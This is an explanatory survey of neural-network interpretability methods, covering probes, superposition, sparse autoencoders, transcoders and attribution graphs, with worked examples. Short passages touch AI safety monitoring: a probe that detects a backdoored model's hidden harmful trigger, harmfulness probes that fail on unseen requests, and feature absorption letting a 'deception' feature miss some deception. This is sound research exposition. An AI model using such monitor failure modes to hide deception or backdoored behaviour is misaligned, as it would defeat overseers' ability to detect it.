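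Relevance scores are also used for more than explaining single predictions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes them for forecasting models, using gradient times input with an altered backward pass, and averages their sizes over many inputs to estimate how much each variable matters overall. Because the backward pass assigns relevance to every hidden neuron on its way to the input, the documentation for AttnLRP's software library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), recommends AttnLRP for finding and labelling the neurons and sparse-autoencoder features behind a prediction.

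## How learned features are found

Single neurons are the simplest candidates for learned features. A researcher can run a large dataset through the network, pick out the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common.

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly are simple to collect, but they can easily be misread. If a neuron detects snouts, its top photographs will also contain ears and fur, and the photographs alone don't show whether the neuron detects snouts, ears or fur. Looking only at the top photographs also misses anything that activates the neuron more weakly.

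### Network dissection

Network dissection replaces the researcher's impression with a measurement, the overlap between a channel's active regions and labelled concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compute this score in three steps:

1. Record the channel's activations at every position of every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
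3. For each of 1,197 concepts, count the pixels that are in both the marked and the labelled regions, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them.

Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 are in both. Together the regions cover 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This is lenient, since two 1,000-pixel regions pass if they share only 77 pixels. A different threshold changes the number of detectors, but they found that it doesn't change which networks have more.

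Network Dissection also asked people whether its labels fitted the highlighted parts of images. In the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there because the dataset has few names for the simple patterns that early layers detect. The method can't find a concept that nobody has labelled.

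Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. They randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer, which turns each of its 256 channels into a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network could undo it and classify just as well, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. In this network, concepts therefore align with single channels far more often than with random directions.

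### Feature visualization and regularisation

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset, because it adjusts random noise by gradient ascent. Each step applies the update

*x* ← *x* + η × ∂*a*/∂*x*

where *x* is the image, *a* is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. For *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂) in the two-neuron network, the derivative is (2, 1), so each step raises *x*₁ by twice as much as *x*₂. If the neuron is off, the derivative is zero and the process can't start.

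Nothing in the update keeps the image realistic. According to *Feature Visualization*, the unconstrained process usually ends in noise and fine repetitive patterns that strongly activate the neuron but don't occur in photographs. The results resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. The causes are only partly understood. One is that many networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient.

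Researchers therefore add regularisation, meaning constraints that favour natural-looking images. There are three main kinds:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but also weaken real edges.
- **Transformation robustness** shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step. Patterns that work only at one exact position don't survive.
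- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that resemble real data, for example those that a second, generative network can produce. The results look the most realistic, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

Weak regularisation produces unnatural images, while strong regularisation brings back the problem with dataset examples, since a realistic snout comes with ears and fur.

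### Probes

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can search for it directly with a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how researchers have used these classifiers to look for linguistic properties in a wide variety of models. The usual kind is linear and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a learned direction, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. To find out whether a layer represents grammatical number, a researcher labels sentences as having a singular or plural subject, records the layer's activations, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple function can read.

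Probes need labels and a concept chosen in advance, so they can't discover a feature that nobody thought of. They also depend heavily on their training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests to the language model Gemma 3 4B. One was 99.6 percent accurate on data like its training data but 29.5 percent on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests it hadn't seen. It had probably learned wording typical of its training set instead of harmfulness.

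One reason to keep probes small is that a large probe may learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns. For example, if the activations only identify the words, a large probe could learn to infer the grammar from them on its own.

Even a small, accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The output of the two-neuron network is *s* = 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂. Suppose a probe with the direction (4, −3) predicts some concept perfectly. Moving the activation by (4, −3) changes the output by 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the output doesn't depend on the value the probe measures.

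Researchers can test for use by erasing the information. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If erasing information from a model makes it do worse at a task, the information probably mattered, unless the erasure also damaged something else. If its performance doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere.

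For detection alone, it is enough that the information is present in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe's creators fitted it to simple question pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes or no. It still scored prompts with the trigger higher than prompts without it more than 99 percent of the time.

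### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Probes look for directions instead of single neurons. Directions are worth looking for even without a concept in mind, because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models.

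The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two neurons, for instance, if their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

- *d*₁ = (1, 0)
- *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

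| Active features | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two read −0.5 and ReLU sets them to 0, so the result is exactly right. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading, and both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and all three read 0, as if none were active. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with two.

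Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57 percent if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features *x* into fewer neurons, *h* = *Wx*, and to recover them as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). With five features of different importance and two neurons, the number of features the network kept depended on their sparsity, or how often they were absent. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours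 in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to each neighbour's output. A negative constant in *b* can push this error below zero, and ReLU then removes it. A version of the network without ReLU never represented more features than it had neurons.

Large layers can represent many more features than two neurons can, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. These experiments show that superposition can happen, but they don't measure how much of it happens in a large language model. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can also form when a layer has enough neurons for every feature.

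The residual stream is another reason not to look for features only in individual neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron in a hidden layer separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. No such function acts on the residual stream, so its features can point in any direction, and its individual numbers have no special meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds many features in superposition, but only a few are active at a time, it may be possible to recover their directions without labels. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

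*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*ₚ) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*ₚ

Each row of *W*ₑ is a direction used to detect one feature, and each column of *W*_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The constants *b*ₚ and *b*ₑ are also learned. Training leaves the original model unchanged and minimises the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, known as the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, which would make the result very hard to interpret.

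In the triangle example, an SAE could use *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ for both detection and reconstruction, with its constants at zero. It would turn the activation (1, 0) into *z* = (1, 0, 0) and rebuild it exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it would compute *z* = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuild (0.25, 0.43), half of the real activation.

The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If an activation consists of a single feature of strength 1, and *z* is the SAE's value for that strength, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*. This is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE's value is 0.9. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the features sparser. Halving every feature strength and doubling the length of the decoder's directions halves the penalty, but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged. To prevent this, researchers usually fix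 the length of each direction at 1.

### Choosing which features are active

Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, known as L0, and not on their strengths. However, this number doesn't change when a feature's strength changes slightly, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't guide training. Two newer designs control L0 in other ways.

Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the L1 penalty is no longer needed. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. The table applies the three rules to the values 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5.

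| Rule | What stays active | How training limits the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive value | L1 penalty on strengths | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with *k* = 2 | The two largest values | The choice of *k* | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 | Values above their own thresholds | L0 penalty on the number active | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0 |

Learning the thresholds in JumpReLU involves the same zero-gradient problem. For a single activation, moving a threshold slightly almost never changes which features pass. But the average loss over many activations does change, because a few values lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average change from the values within a narrow window around the threshold.

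The three designs were compared on the model Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. For the same number of active features, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. Despite the differences in reconstruction, the features of all three were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests.

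A later variant, Batch TopK, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Barez and colleagues report that values of *k* between 32 and 150 are common. The total number of features is far larger. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They also found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

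### Labelling the features

An SAE finds feature directions but does not label them. A person can label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but 16 million features are too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline in which language models write the labels and help to score them. They also introduced five scoring methods that cost less to run than earlier ones. One of these, intervention scoring, assesses the effects of changing a feature and can explain features that other scoring methods miss.

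The score matters because a label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high under an earlier method because it covers every case where the feature is active. It also covers many cases where the feature is inactive, but that method gave those too little weight. The problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

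More recent systems test labels before accepting them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposes several labels for a feature, writes prompts meant to distinguish them, and revises the labels based on which prompts activate the feature. These labels were better than those written in a single attempt.

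Ordinary prose also makes feature labels vague and inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces prose with a small structured language. Labels in this language were as accurate as prose labels but shorter and more consistent. Because the labels have a fixed structure, researchers can also use them to measure how feature complexity changes from layer to layer.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

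An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. In a transformer, much of that computation happens in MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each layer has one after its attention step, and it transforms the activation at each token position separately. A transcoder is trained with the same two loss terms as an SAE, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each feature as having an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output.

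| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The outputs of all MLPs, using features from the same and earlier layers |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | All of those activations, from one shared set of feature strengths |

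Transcoders can be as large as SAEs. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single MLP neurons, so transcoders can also find structure that was already visible in the model.

With ordinary transcoders, a feature that persists through ten layers can appear ten times. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this by letting a feature contribute directly to every later MLP. Each layer needs a separate decoder for itself and every later layer, so the computation needed for training rises steeply with depth. A 40-layer model needs 820 decoders. According to Barez and colleagues, training a full set for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

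Crosscoders avoid the same repetition by describing all the layers with one list of feature strengths. Researchers also use them to compare two models, such as a model before and after further training. A feature that helps to reconstruct only the later model may be new. But Barez and colleagues warn that crosscoders with an L1 penalty can make features look new when they aren't, and that Batch TopK reduces the problem without removing it. Further training can also rotate the direction of an old feature, making it look new.

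### Reconstruction error and dead features

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and the size of the error depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE. One common measure compares the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance, but zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The SAE's features therefore miss some information in the activations that the model uses.

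Reducing the error isn't enough either, because an SAE can do that without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would then make no error with only one feature active at a time.

Many features also die, meaning that they stop activating. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the features in their SAEs died. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by starting training with each feature's encoder and decoder directions equal, and by adding a loss term that uses dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. That still left more than a million of its 16 million features dead.

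### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one feature in a small SAE often has several in a larger one. For example, "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, since both features are easy to recognise and a researcher can combine them, but it means that the size of the SAE partly determines what counts as a single feature. Features can also differ between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points.

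Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with "s". It is active on most such words but inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short" correctly. A more specific feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction includes part of the direction for "starts with s".

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the word "short" activates both, and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them also reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. An L0 penalty would fall from 2λ to λ. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept occurs only together with a broader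 one.

Deleting features one at a time in Gemma confirmed the explanation. Deleting the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to identify the first letter of "short". After the "starts with s" part was removed from this feature's direction, deleting the feature had little effect.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. None of the SAEs' first-letter features matched a linear probe. Absorption matters most for monitoring, because a feature labelled "deception" could work on nearly every example a researcher checks and still fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

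### Reading a feature from its weights

Labels based on activating texts describe when a feature is active but not how it affects the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer this effect from the weights alone. They compare a feature's encoder direction with every token's embedding to find the tokens that tend to activate it. They then compare its decoder direction with the weights that score the next token to find the tokens it makes more likely. One feature of Gemma 2 9B, for example, raises the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

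Using the second comparison, Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied promote a coherent group of tokens, though the exact proportion depends on thresholds they set by inspecting the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion rises from near zero in the early layers to over 50 percent in the last. Features with a coherent group of input tokens become less common in later layers, so early features mostly recognise tokens and late ones mostly predict them.

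To check these readings, Liu and Deng deleted features while the models were running. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer tested, deleting a coherent feature changed the score of its main token more than deleting a comparable incoherent feature did. Lists of tokens explain little about the remaining features. Some of these may instead affect where the next layer attends, which Liu and Deng study with a similar comparison of weights.

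### Parameter decomposition

SAEs and transcoders approximate activations with a new network, which may not work in the same way as the original. Parameter decomposition divides up the model's own weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads one direction, *v*, and writes to one direction, *u*. There can be more pieces than neurons, which allows for superposition. The aim is to find pieces of which only a few matter for any given input.

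In the two-neuron network, one piece could hold the weights of *h*₁ and another the weights of *h*₂. At the input (2, 1), *h*₂ is off, so the network doesn't need the second piece, and deleting it leaves the score at 15. At (1, 4), the sum for *h*₂ is 3, and deleting the second piece lowers the score from 30 to 18.

An earlier method of this kind, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied to small transformers, tests whether pieces are needed by weakening them at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the test harder. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token position. The training procedure then searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, and adjusts the pieces and the estimates to reduce that damage. Removing all the unimportant pieces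 together would be a weaker test, because it could miss two pieces with opposite effects, where removing either one changes the output but removing both does not.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token position. The method works on attention as well as MLPs, and many of the attention pieces span several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting.

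The accuracy comparison is less clear. With each method trained in its usual way, the decomposition damaged the model less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This general advantage disappeared when the methods had the same training objective, though the decomposition was more robust when the evaluation differed from the training. With only the important pieces kept, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training.

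The estimates of importance fail when an optimiser searches long enough for the most damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far these removals moved the model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. They argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they don't consider this one robust to the longer searches.

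### Other ways to find or create readable features

Older statistical methods, such as independent component analysis (ICA), may also have been dismissed too soon. ICA looks for directions whose strengths vary independently. Early comparisons found no advantage over SAEs, but Barez and colleagues report that Liu and Han got results comparable to those of SAEs in 2026 and blamed the earlier failures on implementations poorly suited to neural networks.

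Another option is to train the model itself to be easier to interpret. Weight-sparse transformers, for instance, are trained with a limit on the number of nonzero weights, which tightens as training proceeds. The earlier softmax linear unit made the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others. This gave more neurons a single clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which the next layer normalisation amplified again.

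## Methods that take gradients through learned features

Back-propagation computes derivatives for every hidden layer, and learned features are directions in those layers. Combining the two approaches therefore takes little more than a dot product. If *g* is the gradient of an output with respect to a layer's activations, and *d* is a feature's direction in that layer, then *g* · *d* is the rate at which the output changes as the feature gets stronger. Methods that use this product differ in where the direction comes from, which output they differentiate, and whether they take the gradient for one input or average it over many.

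### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an early method of this kind, in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to distinguish the two sets. The probe's direction *v* is the concept activation vector. For each photograph of a zebra, the researcher computes the derivative of the "zebra" score along *v*. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive.

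The derivative gives evidence that the output depends on the concept, which a probe does not. In the two-neuron network with *s* = 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂, the gradient at the hidden layer is (3, 4). A concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6) has a derivative of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The direction (4, −3), the earlier example of a probe that accurately detects something the network doesn't use, has a derivative of 0.

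TCAV uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Even a probe trained on two sets of random pictures gives a direction, and the derivative along it may happen to be positive for most zebras. Kim and colleagues therefore train many vectors with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. This test can't detect a badly chosen set of examples. If most of the striped pictures show animals, the vector will partly represent "animal", and the zebra score will probably rise along it for that reason too.

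### Attribution to channels and dictionary features

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Chris Olah and colleagues, also 2018) uses the channels that the classifier already has, so the user doesn't need to choose a concept in advance. It shows each channel as a feature visualization instead of a number, and scores it for a class by multiplying the channel's activation by the gradient of the class score. This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. In the two-neuron network at the input (2, 1), the activation is (5, 0), so the attributions are 5 × 3 = 15 and 0 × 4 = 0.

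For a photograph of a Labrador and a tiger cat, detectors for floppy ears contributed to the label "Labrador retriever" and detectors for pointed ears to "tiger cat". Grad-CAM had already weighted channels by their gradients, but it summed them into one heatmap, which shows where the evidence for a class is. A list of channels also shows which features make up that evidence.

The same calculation works if SAE features replace the channels. For a feature with direction *dᵢ* and strength *zᵢ*, the attribution for a class is *zᵢ*(*g* · *dᵢ*). If a snout feature has a strength of 4 and the class score rises by 0.5 for each unit of it, the feature contributes 2. This contribution is exact if the layers after the SAE are linear. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is not attributed to any feature. In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues described the approach in general terms for image models. They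 treat finding concepts as dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and scoring concepts as attribution, so any attribution method can score the concepts in any dictionary.

A researcher can also take the gradient of a feature with respect to the pixels to see which part of the picture activated it. Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with relevance instead of plain gradients. It starts from the class score, keeps only the relevance of a chosen channel at one hidden layer, and propagates that relevance back to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for each channel, such as one for the snout and another for the fur.

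### Attribution patching

An attribution at a hidden layer is a prediction about the effect of an intervention, and language model researchers test such predictions with activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and choose a measure *m*, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". They then rerun the first prompt with one internal part of the model set to the value it had on the second. If *m* falls sharply, that part carried information about whether the subject was plural.

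Each part needs its own run, so testing 10,000 parts takes 10,000 runs. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, proposed attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

effect of replacing *a* with *a*′ ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Two forward passes supply *a* and *a*′ for every part, and one backward pass supplies every derivative.

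In the two-neuron network, the activation is (5, 0) at the input (2, 1) and (6, 3) at the input (1, 4). The estimated effect of patching the first neuron is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3, and that of patching the second is (3 − 0) × 4 = 12. Both estimates are exact because the output is a linear function of the hidden layer, and they add up to the rise in the score from 15 to 30.

The estimate has the same weaknesses as the gradient where the rest of the network isn't linear. For example, if the output has saturated, the estimate is zero even if the patch has a large effect. Averaging the gradient along the path from *a* to *a*′, as integrated gradients does, corrects this. Attention causes a similar problem, because the softmax levels off when one token gets nearly all the weight. To fix this, János Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024 recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient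 only for the remaining steps.

### Sparse feature circuits

Samuel Marks and colleagues applied attribution patching to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Earlier circuits in language models consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, which usually do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues build circuits from smaller parts:

1. They train SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and MLPs and on the residual stream, and write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error.
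2. They estimate each feature's effect on a measure, such as the preference for the right verb form, using attribution patching or the more accurate version with integrated gradients.
3. They keep the features whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, estimate the effects that pass from one kept feature to another, and keep the strong connections.

The circuit includes the reconstruction errors as separate parts. If they were left out, the model would be running on imperfect reconstructions, and the circuit would describe a slightly different model. Including them also shows how much of the behaviour passes through parts that nobody can interpret. Researchers choose the threshold, and a lower one gives a more complete circuit that is harder to read.

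### Attribution graphs

In a sparse feature circuit, each connection is an estimate of an effect that passes through attention, normalisation and MLPs, which are all non-linear. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead build a substitute for the model in which the connections between features are exactly linear for a given prompt, then draw the graph of the substitute.

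Three changes make the substitute linear. First, the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. Second, the method fixes the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so attention only moves information between tokens in fixed proportions. Third, it fixes the divisor in each normalisation step at its value on the prompt. The method also adds the transcoder's errors back as constants so that the substitute produces exactly the model's output on this prompt.

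Only multiplications and additions remain between two features. One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight, which is the derivative of the second feature's input with respect to the first feature's strength. Suppose a feature with a strength of 2 writes the direction (1, 0.5), and a later feature reads the direction (0.5, 1). The weight is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the contribution is 2. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an error contributes 0.3, the later feature's input is 1.8, apart from any constant of its own. The contributions always add up in this way, which is a form of completeness.

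The finished graph has the prompt's tokens at one end, the candidate next tokens at the other, and active features and errors in between. It is usually far too large to read, so a pruning step removes the parts with little influence on the output, and researchers group similar features by hand.

Holding attention weights and normalisation constant, as relevance propagation for transformers did in 2022, leaves out why the model attended where it did. It also means that the graph describes only the unmodified model on one prompt. When a researcher deletes a feature to test the graph, the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the set of active features can all change.

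### When an intervention changes which features are active

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) examined the last of these changes using a simpler kind of graph. It connects the features of a TopK SAE at one layer with those of a TopK SAE at the next.

Suppose the later SAE keeps only the highest-scoring feature. Two features score 3.0 and 2.9, and an intervention at the earlier layer lowers the first score by 0.2.

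| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Strengths before | 3.0 | 0 |
| Scores after | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Strengths after, as the standard graph predicts | 2.8 | 0 |
| True strengths after | 0 | 2.9 |

The standard graph correctly predicts the change in the first feature's score but assumes that this feature stays active. The second feature now has the higher score, so it replaces the first. Li measures a prediction's error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and a prediction of no change has an error of 1. The standard graph's error in this example is 0.97.

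Such switches are common. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, deleting one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When the set changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change. Reducing a feature's strength by a tenth instead of deleting it changed the set in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

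Li's margin graph corrects the prediction by adding the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then applying TopK again. In the example, this gives the true strengths, 0 and 2.9. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the margin graph reduced the median error after deleting one feature from 0.739 to 0.121. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the layer between the two SAEs, and Li proves that the margin graph is exact where that layer is linear.

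ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem because a feature's strength rises from zero when it becomes active, instead of jumping. On the one ReLU pair in the study, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, where a feature's strength jumps when its score crosses a threshold, so their graphs could miss similar switches.

The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put each graph's predicted feature strengths back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting preference for the correct verb form with the preference after the real intervention. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237.

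In the example, if the two features have perpendicular directions, replacing 3.0 of one with 2.9 of the other moves the SAE's reconstruction by about 4.2, although the activation may have moved by only a few tenths. The SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels most of the difference, but the test kept the error at its old value. In the public TopK SAEs, the features that switched on or off typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's activation moved.

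Many of the switches therefore seem to be changes in the SAE's description of the model, not in what the model does. This matters to anyone who uses a graph to explain the model's computation. The evidence on outputs, though, comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. The margin graph doesn't save time either. For 48 interventions at one token position on a high-end AI chip, it took 3.5 times as long as rerunning the layer for each one.

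### The Jacobian lens

All these methods need a direction before they can use the gradient, whether it comes from labelled pictures, a neuron or an SAE. The Jacobian lens instead gets its directions from the gradient itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the method. Anthropic says that, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later.

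The method builds on the logit lens, which dates from 2020. A transformer scores the next token by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix *W*_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The results are often readable in late layers but gibberish in earlier ones, because the model represents the same concept along different directions at different depths.

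The Jacobian lens adds a translation from the earlier layer to the last one. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, with one row for each output number and one column for each input number. Gurnee and colleagues compute the derivatives of the final residual stream at position *t*′ with respect to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and average them over a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions in which *t*′ is the same as *t* or later:

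*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

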